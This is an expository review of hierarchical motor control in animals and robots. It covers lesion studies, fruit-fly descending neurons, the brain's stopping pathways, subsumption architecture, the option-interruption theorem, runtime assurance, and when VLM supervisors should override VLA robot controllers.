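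The difference appeared the first time a step collapsed. Most of the controls either adjusted their movement or stopped to investigate the step. Eight of the 11 rats with lesions simply halted, some for several seconds, compared with one of the 11 controls. Rats with the largest lesions halted, while those with the smallest reacted much like controls. Two of five other rats with more extensive cortical damage initially kept walking as if nothing had changed.

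This comparison depends on one event per rat, because a first surprise cannot be repeated, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). It suggests that the motor cortex matters most when an unfamiliar event requires a quick new response. At first, the lower levels could stop the old movement but had no suitable movement to replace it. With practice, they could cope with the same disturbance.

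### Descending neurons in the fruit fly

Researchers can do much finer experiments in fruit flies than in mammals, where they usually stimulate or damage thousands of cells at once. About 1,300 descending neurons connect the fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, to its nerve cord, the equivalent of the spinal cord. Maps of all the connections in both structures now show which cells each descending neuron contacts.

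Some of a fly's descending neurons act like commands for whole behaviours. A single impulse in a giant fibre, one of a pair of very thick neurons, can trigger an escape jump. In 2018 Jessica Cande and colleagues used light to activate a large collection of descending neurons in freely moving flies. Most of the neurons produced recognizable behaviours, and different neurons often produced the same one. The effect often depended on what the fly had been doing beforehand, so activating a neuron did not fully determine the movement.

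Jonas Braun, Pavan Ramdya and colleagues showed in 2024 that some descending neurons that appear to command a behaviour work by recruiting other descending neurons. They compared intact flies with headless ones, in which the descending fibres remained in the nerve cord but had lost their connections in the brain. Stimulating the neurons for backward walking still made headless flies walk backward, but stimulating those for forward walking or grooming no longer produced the complete behaviour. One cell may therefore start a complex action while many others supply its parts.

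Other descending neurons adjust the details. Also in 2024, Helen Yang, Rachel Wilson and colleagues studied two types that help a walking fly turn. One lengthens the strides on the outside of the turn, and the other weakens those on the inside. The same neuron can have opposite effects at different points in the step cycle. Its signal is detailed enough to change particular strides, but its effect at each moment still depends on the rhythm in the nerve cord.

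The fly therefore has a few cells that can start a behaviour and others that can modify it without taking over its rhythm. This fits the idea of varying how much detail a controller specifies, although these experiments do not show how the fly's brain selects which signals to combine.

### Predictions or task variables

Activating a neuron shows what it can cause but not what its signal represents. Merel and colleagues illustrate this with a disagreement between Karl Friston and Emanuel Todorov. Friston holds that descending signals "are in themselves predictions of sensory consequences". Todorov and colleagues propose that the levels should communicate through variables chosen to suit the animal's range of tasks.

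In Friston's theory, called active inference, the brain predicts the sensory readings that the intended movement would produce. Spinal reflexes then reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual readings. In a much simplified form,

$$u = k\,(\hat{y} - y)$$

where *ŷ* is the predicted reading, *y* is the actual one, *k* is the strength of the reflex and *u* is the muscle command. If the elbow is at 60 degrees and the prediction is 90, the reflex moves the arm until the two agree. The prediction begins as a false description of the arm and becomes true because the arm moves.

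Under Todorov's proposal, the signal might instead describe a change in the hand's position and leave the shoulder and elbow to the lower level. Both theories leave the muscle commands to the lower level, but a prediction for every joint is closer to the reference motion that a humanoid robot tracks, while the hand's position is closer to a goal.

An experiment could separate them by changing the posture and the task independently. A person could first touch a point with a fingertip while the elbow is raised, then touch it again with the elbow lowered, which changes the predicted joint readings but leaves the fingertip in the same position. The person could then keep the same posture while the task changes from touching that point to touching anywhere on a line through it. The predicted readings would stay the same, but the variable that matters for the task would change.

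| Comparison | Signal predicts joint readings | Signal gives the task variable |
|---|---|---|
| Same fingertip position, different elbow position | changes | stays the same |
| Same posture, different task | stays the same | changes |

Behaviour alone may not distinguish the minimum intervention principle from active inference, so researchers would have to record the descending signals. Under the minimum intervention principle, a push that moves the elbow but not the fingertip should produce little correction. Active inference can also account for this, because it allows the brain to give some predictions less weight than others. The recordings would therefore have to distinguish a change in the prediction from a change in its weight.

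Existing recordings do not settle the dispute. Lopes and colleagues list studies in which motor cortex activity correlated with muscle force, the direction or speed of movement, and limb mechanics. These quantities usually change together in natural movement, so a neuron that represents one will often correlate with the others. Merel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered what mice saw in a virtual environment. Circuits in motor cortex helped correct the movement when the view did not match the prediction. This shows that motor cortex uses predictions, but the signal it sends down could still be a correction to a task variable.

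### Attention and practised skill

Skilled people can deliberately attend to the details of a movement. If lower levels take over those details with practice, attending to them might interfere with the movement.

In 2002, Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues tested how attending to one's own movements affects performance. Experienced golfers putted while either listening for a particular tone or monitoring their swing and saying "stop" the moment it ended. They putted less accurately when they monitored the swing. In a second experiment, people dribbled a football through a line of cones while either listening for a particular word or keeping track of which side of the foot had touched the ball. Experienced players using their right foot did worse when they attended to the foot. Novices did better when they attended to it, and so did experienced players using their less practised left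 foot.

The reversal resembles the results from rats, which needed their motor cortex to learn a routine but not to perform it. However, attention to a movement differs from a detailed signal from the cortex. Saying "stop" at the right moment in the swing was an extra task, and it could have disturbed the golfers' timing even if their brains sent the same motor signals.

Gabriele Wulf and colleagues claimed more broadly that people perform and learn better when they focus on the effect of a movement (an external focus) than when they focus on their body (an internal focus). In a 1998 experiment, beginners practised on a ski simulator, a platform that slides from side to side on wheels. Those who concentrated on pushing the wheels made larger movements than those who concentrated on pushing with their feet, even though the wheels were directly under their feet.

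In 2021 Lee-Kuen Chua, Wulf and colleagues combined 73 such studies of immediate performance and 40 of learning in a meta-analysis. They measured the advantage of an external focus as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. An external focus gave better results on every measure, for both beginners and skilled people.

Brad McKay, Michael Carter and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and reached a very different conclusion. Studies that find a clear advantage are more likely to be published, or to have that result reported, than studies that find none, so averaging only the available results exaggerates the effect. McKay and colleagues used several statistical models of this bias to estimate the average without it.

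| Measure | Advantage of external focus, 2021 (*g*) | After correction for bias, 2024 (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance during practice | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| The same task later | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| A changed version of the task | 0.58 | 0.09 |

If scores are normally distributed, a *g* of 0.58 means that about 72 per cent of people using an external focus score above the average for people using an internal focus. With a *g* of 0.15, the share falls to about 56 per cent.

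The correction depends on assumptions about results that nobody can observe. The data favoured no effect over an effect by a factor of 5.75 for performance during practice, but by only 1.3 for later performance of the same task, which is close to undecided. The effects also varied considerably between studies, so an external focus may help in some situations. The reanalysis leaves little support for the claim that an external focus is generally better, so this line of research adds little to the case for abstract goals. The reanalysis does not overturn the golf and football results, which compared attention to the movement with attention to something unrelated.

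### The brain's stopping pathway

Sometimes the upper level has to stop a movement altogether. The basal ganglia do this partly by strengthening an existing inhibition. Their output cells normally inhibit movement centres, including the midbrain region that starts walking. One pathway through the striatum starts an action by releasing part of this inhibition. A faster route, the hyperdirect pathway, runs from the frontal cortex straight to the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output cells and so increases the inhibition.

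Researchers study stopping by asking people to press a button when a signal appears, but to hold back if a second signal follows. The usual account treats the result as a race between starting and stopping. The person stops in time if

$$\text{delay of the stop signal} + \text{time needed to stop} < \text{time needed to start}$$

Suppose the person takes 400 milliseconds to start pressing and 200 to respond to a stop signal. A stop signal that arrives after 150 milliseconds takes effect at 350, in time to prevent the press. One that arrives after 250 milliseconds takes effect at 450, after the movement has begun.

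In 2013 Robert Schmidt, Joshua Berke and colleagues recorded such a race in rats. Cells in the subthalamic nucleus responded quickly to a stop signal whether or not the rat stopped. Cells in one output area of the basal ganglia responded only when the rat stopped. To prevent the movement, the stop signal had to reach the output area before the signal to start the movement took effect there.

The fast signal is broad. When people stop a hand movement, leg muscles that are not involved in the task may also become briefly less excitable. This lack of precision has a drawback, but it lets the brain act without first working out which muscles to restrain. Experiments on rats by Nicolas Mallet and colleagues in 2016 suggest that a second signal, from another part of the basal ganglia to the striatum, then cancels the action that was about to start.

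Lower levels can also stop a movement, so stopping does not always need a detailed instruction from the cortex. Ryczko describes cells in the midbrain region that stop a walking mouse when researchers activate them. These cells are close to the ones that make it run. Choosing what to do next can be harder, as it was for the rats that halted on the collapsing step.

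## When the higher level should override the lower

Suppose a child runs into the corridor in front of the robot carrying the coffee. The high-level controller could modulate the walk by commanding a lower speed. It could interrupt the current command and send a new destination. It could replace the low-level controller for a few seconds and set the joint commands itself, or it could stop the robot.

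| Act | What the high-level controller sends | What the low-level controller still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Modulating | an adjustment to the current behaviour | how to carry it out |
| Interrupting | a new command before the old one is complete | how to carry out the new command |
| Replacing | the movements themselves | nothing, until it gets control back |
| Stopping | a halt | at most, how to keep its balance |

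Merel and colleagues wrote that a high-level system might sometimes override the lower one entirely, but they did not say when. Engineers had already proposed several rules for this, and recent robot experiments show what happens when a system follows one of them.

### Brooks's layered robot

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) introduced the subsumption architecture, in which each layer of control adds an ability to the layers below it. On Brooks's robot, layer 0 avoided contact with objects, layer 1 made the robot wander, and layer 2 picked distant places to explore. Brooks debugged the lowest layer thoroughly before he added the next, and never altered it afterwards.

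Each layer consists of small modules that send messages to one another along wires. For a fixed time, a higher layer can suppress a module's input, replacing the usual messages with its own, or inhibit a module's output, blocking the messages without replacing them.

In layer 0, for example, a module turns the robot away from nearby obstacles. When layer 1 has a heading to follow, it suppresses that module's command and sends its own heading, which already takes the obstacles into account. If the robot has been idle for a few seconds, layer 2 inhibits the wandering so that the robot can take pictures and look for a free corridor from a fixed spot.

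The lower layers keep computing commands even while a higher layer is blocking them. Each block lasts only as long as its timer, so the higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it crashes or responds too slowly, the timer runs out and the lower layer's commands reach the motors again. The robot then stops exploring but still avoids obstacles.

The timer gives no protection against a higher layer that keeps sending bad commands. Brooks's robot had some protection from a module in layer 0 that halted it whenever the sonar detected an object straight ahead. The higher layers changed the robot's heading without blocking the halt signal. When faulty sonar readings placed a goal behind a wall, the robot came to rest near the wall, and layer 2 detected that it was idle and began a new search. The robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision,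 although the people around it took care to move slowly.

In this design, a higher layer overrides the lower one whenever it sends a message. The system does not compare the two commands to determine which is better.

### The interruption theorem

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) made that comparison for options. Their system stops an option *ω* early in any state *s* where continuing (worth *Q*) is worth less than choosing again (worth *V*):

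$$Q(s, \omega) < V(s)$$

The theorem guarantees that this never lowers the value of any state. If the next option has some chance of being interrupted, the value strictly rises.

The proof begins with a system that may interrupt only its first option and then returns to its original behaviour. If no interruption occurs, nothing has changed. If one occurs after *k* steps, the system has collected the same rewards up to that point, but from then on it can expect *V* instead of the smaller *Q*. The average change in value is therefore

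$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^k\,(V(s_k) - Q(s_k, \omega))\big] \ge 0$$

where runs without an interruption contribute zero. The same argument then applies to the second option, the third, and so on. Repeating it without end gives a system that interrupts whenever this pays, and no repetition can have lowered the value.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the theorem with an agent that crosses a flat area by heading for one landmark after another. The trip took 600 steps when the agent had to reach each landmark, but 474 when it could switch to the next one early and cut the corners. The best possible path took 425, so interruption removed almost three-quarters of the extra steps. In another example, one controller brought a sliding mass to rest at position 1 and another did so at position 2. Without interruption, the mass had to stop at position 1 on the way to position 2, and the trip took more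 than 200 steps. With interruption, it took 121.

These gains require almost no extra computation, because an agent that has planned with options already has both values. The guarantee depends on those values being correct.

### Switching costs and wrong estimates

Suppose continuing is worth 6 and switching is worth 8 before subtracting a penalty for the switch. If the penalty is 1, switching is worth 7 and the system should switch. If the penalty is 3, switching is worth only 5 and the system should continue. The theorem still holds, provided *V* includes the penalty.

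The upper level has only estimates of these values, and modest errors reverse the answer. In every row below, the true values are still 6 and 8.

| Cost of switching | Estimated value of continuing | Estimated value of switching, before the cost | Decision | True consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | switch | gains 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 | continue | misses a gain of 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | continue | avoids a loss of 1 |
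| 3 | 6 | 9.5 | switch | loses 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8 | switch | loses 1 |

The case in the last row is a particular danger when the high-level controller has little information about the body. For example, a robot leaning hard into a turn may look as if it is falling, so the upper level undervalues a movement that the lower level has under control.

Frequent checks make mistaken switches more likely. Suppose switching carries a penalty of 3, which makes it a net loss of 1, and the estimated gain has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A single check leads to a mistaken switch 31 per cent of the time. Over ten checks with independent errors, the chance of at least one mistaken switch is more than 97 per cent. At the next check, the system can correct a mistaken decision to continue, but it cannot undo a switch. Requiring an estimated gain of at least 3 before switching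 would reduce the chance over ten checks to about 21 per cent, though it would delay some switches that are worth making.

### Simple controllers that take over from capable ones

Engineers often let a less capable controller override a more capable one. In runtime assurance, a monitor supervises a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, and switches to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a safety limit. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running system.

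The monitor checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over at the next check, so the monitor does not have to judge whether the capable controller has a good plan. As long as the simple controller could do this, the capable controller is free to do anything.

Suppose the coffee robot has a top speed *v* of 2 metres a second, and its simple controller does nothing but brake, at a rate *b* of 2 metres per second squared. If the monitor needs a time *T* to respond, it must act when the distance to an obstacle falls to

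$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With a response time of a tenth of a second, that distance is 1.2 metres. If the monitor were a large VLM that took a full second, the distance would be 3 metres, and a robot walking four metres to a closed door would have to brake after about a metre. A slow monitor can still be safe, but it has to intervene so early that the capable controller can do little.

The braking controller deserves priority, even though it can't navigate or carry out the robot's tasks, because engineers can calculate what it will do and a stationary robot is usually safe. Those calculations don't guarantee safety if the floor is wetter than the engineers assumed or the sensors miss a child. A humanoid robot can't safely switch off its motors in mid-stride, so its simple controller must at least be able to keep it upright.

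The halt signal in Brooks's robot came from the lowest layer, and the brain's fast stopping pathway works without singling out the relevant muscles. An override therefore need not come from the highest or most sophisticated level. Letting a lower or simpler level override works best for stopping, because the same response suits many different emergencies, whereas a controller that replaces the lower level's action has to find a better one.

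### How much a scripted override can rescue

Even an override that replaces the lower level's actions can sometimes be crude. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of a simulated robot arm at regular intervals and restarted it many times from the saved states, with and without an override. The override was a fixed script that used no information about the scene. The arm froze, lowered and opened its gripper if the last gripper command called for it, and pulled back. Control then returned to the VLA.

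OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, had failed in 66 attempts. Fourteen of these failures were recoverable, meaning that the researchers found at least one moment from which the VLA would probably have succeeded if it had continued on its own. With the script, the number rose to 33. The script made no difference to the total for another VLA, π0.5, which had 25 recoverable failures out of 55 either way. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the script did harm, reducing the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one condition and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another.

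A useful override also has to come at the right time and not interrupt successful attempts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested several monitors that raise an alarm when an attempt seems to be failing. One measured the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. It caught 88 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average at step 133 of 220, but it also raised an alarm in 7.25 per cent of successful attempts.

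They then calculated whether stopping and restarting after every alarm would help. They counted a reset as a loss of 1 and a typical successful attempt as a loss of 0.1. A failed attempt would have run out of time and required a reset anyway, so catching it early saved only about 0.09. A false alarm lost about 1.24 because it threw away an attempt that would have succeeded. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures. The robot failed in about 14 per cent of attempts. At that rate, restarting would help only if the monitor raised false alarms in no more than 1 per cent of successful attempts. Even if it caught every failure at the first step, the limit would be only about 3 per cent.

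None of these failures did any damage. If catching each failure had also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the monitor would have been worth using with false alarms in up to about 11 per cent of successful attempts, and its actual rate was lower. Whether stopping a robot is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much damage a failure would do.

Responding to alarms with the script instead of a reset reduced the extra penalty by a factor of 3 to 13, because a false alarm then interrupted the attempt without ending it. Even so, no monitor clearly did better than letting the two main VLAs run without intervention.

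### A VLM that takes over from a VLA

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that overrides more selectively. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervises Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model (VLA), in simulated kitchens. The VLA receives the whole task and normally controls the robot. GPT-6 Astra checks the VLA's progress about every eight seconds of simulated motion and does nothing if the current step is advancing.

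If the robot makes no progress for 120 control steps, the VLM reviews the situation and may reword the instruction. It may take over the arm only after two confirmed physical failures at the same step, such as two missed grasps, or after a more serious event such as a dropped object, an unsafe motion or a grasp of the wrong object. It then writes short programs that move the base, arm or gripper before returning control to the VLA.

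In one task, the robot had to choose a suitable tool for peeling a cucumber and place it on a cutting board. When the VLA made no progress, the VLM prompted it to fetch the green-handled peeler, but the robot delivered a knife. The VLM then moved the gripper to the peeler and returned control to the VLA, which finished the task.

Across 200 scenes, supervision raised the success rate from 57.5 to 70.5 per cent. With supervision, the VLA succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes it had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 where it had succeeded alone. The table groups the scenes by the strongest intervention the VLM used.

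| Strongest intervention | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Successes kept | Failed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 92 | 2 |
| New wording | 12 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Takeover | 15 | 9 | 5 | 36 |

Some of these changes were due to chance. When Shen and colleagues repeated the original instruction every 160 steps, without a VLM, the robot succeeded in 56.5 per cent of scenes. It succeeded in nine of the ten rescued scenes that had needed no intervention, but in only six of the 27 that had involved new wording or a takeover. It also failed in all 11 scenes where success had been lost, so the interventions may not have caused those losses.

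Attempts with a takeover succeeded in 20 of 65 cases, while attempts with only new wording succeeded in 19 of 31. Takeovers generally followed harder failures, so this difference does not show that they are a worse method. Leaving the robot alone probably did much to protect the VLA's successes, since the VLM did not intervene in 92 of the 104 successes that the system kept.

Shen and colleagues also worked out how many successes a supervisor can afford to lose. If the lower level succeeds alone in a fraction *b* of attempts, and the supervisor keeps a fraction *r* of those successes and rescues a fraction *s* of the failures, supervision breaks even when

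$$r = 1 - \frac{1-b}{b}\,s$$

As the lower level improves, the higher level has to override it more selectively. In the main test, the system had to keep about 68 per cent of the VLA's successes to break even, and it kept 90 per cent. If the VLA had already succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the rescue rate had been the same, the system would have had to keep about 98 per cent.

Another supervisor, Harness VLA, fell below the break-even point. It relied on notes about each task that its developers had prepared with a different VLA. When it supervised Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 50 scenes, it lost 4 of the 30 successes and rescued 3 of the 20 failures. The two rates were similar, but there were more successes than failures to begin with, so the net result was one fewer success.

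The VLM rescued 24 of 50 failures caused by poor execution (48%) but only 11 of 29 caused by poor decisions (38%), even though its strengths are choosing targets and tracking progress. Many of the execution failures occurred on tasks that the VLA sometimes completed, so another attempt might have been enough.

### What goes wrong at the handover

A takeover requires two changes of control, and either can cause a failure. In three of the successes that Shen and colleagues' system lost, the VLM missed a grasp and its software then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. After five other takeovers, the VLA could not find or select the target from where the VLM had left the robot.

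The initial takeover is especially difficult with human-like hands. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, using a real robot with two arms and two 21-degree-of-freedom hands. A person wearing sensor gloves could take over from the VLA. If the person's hand was open at that moment while the robot was gripping a drill, the robot copied the open hand and loosened its grip. These sudden jumps often made the robot drop its tool or release the drill's trigger.

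Li and colleagues avoided the jump by copying only the changes in the person's fingertip positions since the takeover began. If *h* is the position of the person's fingertip relative to the wrist and *f* is the robot's, the basic target is

$$f_t = f_{t_0} + (h_t - h_{t_0})$$

At the moment of takeover, *t*₀, the bracket is zero, so the robot's hand stays as it is. (The full method also scales the movement to the robot's hand, prevents the fingers from colliding and helps with pinching.) In a bread-clip task, this reduced the average jump in the hand command by 99.8 per cent.

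It also helped after the handover. People took 42.8 seconds on average to pick up and place a set of parts, compared with 52.9 seconds when the robot copied their hands directly. Over ten trials, they had to retry one grasp instead of eight. But they succeeded in pressing the drill's trigger only 8 times out of 10, compared with 10 out of 10 with direct copying.

Returning control requires deciding when the lower level is ready. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compares methods for switching between a robot's policy and a human operator while the robot opens the lid of a box. An earlier method, LazyDAgger, kept the operator in control for too long because the policy and the operator still disagreed during the recovery. A version of AutoIntervene without its check on the policy's proposed actions could return control too early, when the camera image looked familiar but the policy was not yet proposing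 suitable actions. A safe return therefore depends on both whether the scene looks normal and what the lower level would do next.

### When an override is worth its cost

The break-even rule can be extended to a single decision. Let *p* be the probability that the lower level will fail if left alone, *s* the probability that an override would rescue a failing attempt, and *h* the probability that it would ruin a successful one. If a failure costs *L* and the override itself costs *c*, overriding is worthwhile when

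$$\big[p\,s - (1-p)\,h\big]\,L > c$$

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the conditions interact.

| Situation | *p* | *s* | *h* | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.075 |
| Unfamiliar task | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar task, late override | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Unfamiliar task, late override, poor knowledge of the body | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

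Novelty favours an override because it raises *p*. A lower level seldom needs help with a movement it has practised thousands of times, but its habits may not suit a collapsing step or an unfamiliar tool. Merel and colleagues suggest that when an animal slips, higher levels might detect the unexpected event and look for something to hold on to.

Information that only the upper level has can raise *s*. Merel and colleagues cite the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who argued that the higher levels of the nervous system use sight, hearing and smell to coordinate or override automatic movements. But if the upper level can put what it knows into a message the lower level can follow, it should modulate or interrupt the lower level rather than replace it, because the lower level has better feedback for controlling the movement. Shen and colleagues' system similarly tries new wording before a takeover.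 Replacement makes sense when the lower level can't use the message, or when the upper level has a better route to the muscles, as in some primates, whose cortex connects directly to the motor neurons of the fingers.

High stakes raise *L*, which makes the overhead of overriding matter less. But if the bracket is negative, the override ruins more attempts than it rescues, and higher stakes make it more harmful. Stopping is an exception, because the formula assumes that a ruined attempt is as bad as any other failure, whereas an unnecessary halt may delay the task by only a few seconds and a collision may injure someone.

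The higher level must also have enough time to act. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the system made an average of 71 requests to the VLM per attempt, and waiting for the answers took up 87 per cent of the running time. The simulated kitchen apparently paused during these waits, but in a real kitchen a falling glass would reach the floor before the first answer arrived. A slow higher level is better suited to correcting a wrong target or a stalled task, while a reflex or a verified controller at the lower level is better suited to handling fast emergencies.

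Poor knowledge of the body lowers *s* and raises *h*, as in the last row of the table. It also makes *p* hard to estimate, since the higher level may be unable to distinguish a healthy movement from a failing one.

The formula does not account for how an override affects later attempts. If the upper level takes over every difficult case, the lower level practises only the easy ones, so *p* stays high for the difficult cases and the overrides keep seeming justified. Gao and colleagues describe a system, Sirius, that records each human intervention both as a drawback and as training data. They also recommend reporting assisted successes separately, because otherwise the robot appears more autonomous than it is.

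Li and colleagues tested the value of such data by retraining their VLA with an extra hour of recordings, either ordinary remote-control demonstrations or attempts in which a person had corrected the robot. Across three long tasks, the VLAs trained on corrections scored 19 per cent higher on average. Corrections blended with the VLA's own commands generally worked better than full takeovers, probably because they kept the robot closer to situations it would reach by itself.

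Each VLA had only ten test runs per task, so the difference between the two kinds of correction is uncertain. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials per policy. Li and colleagues also warn that the recordings include clumsy recoveries and panicked movements, which the lower level may learn along with the useful ones.
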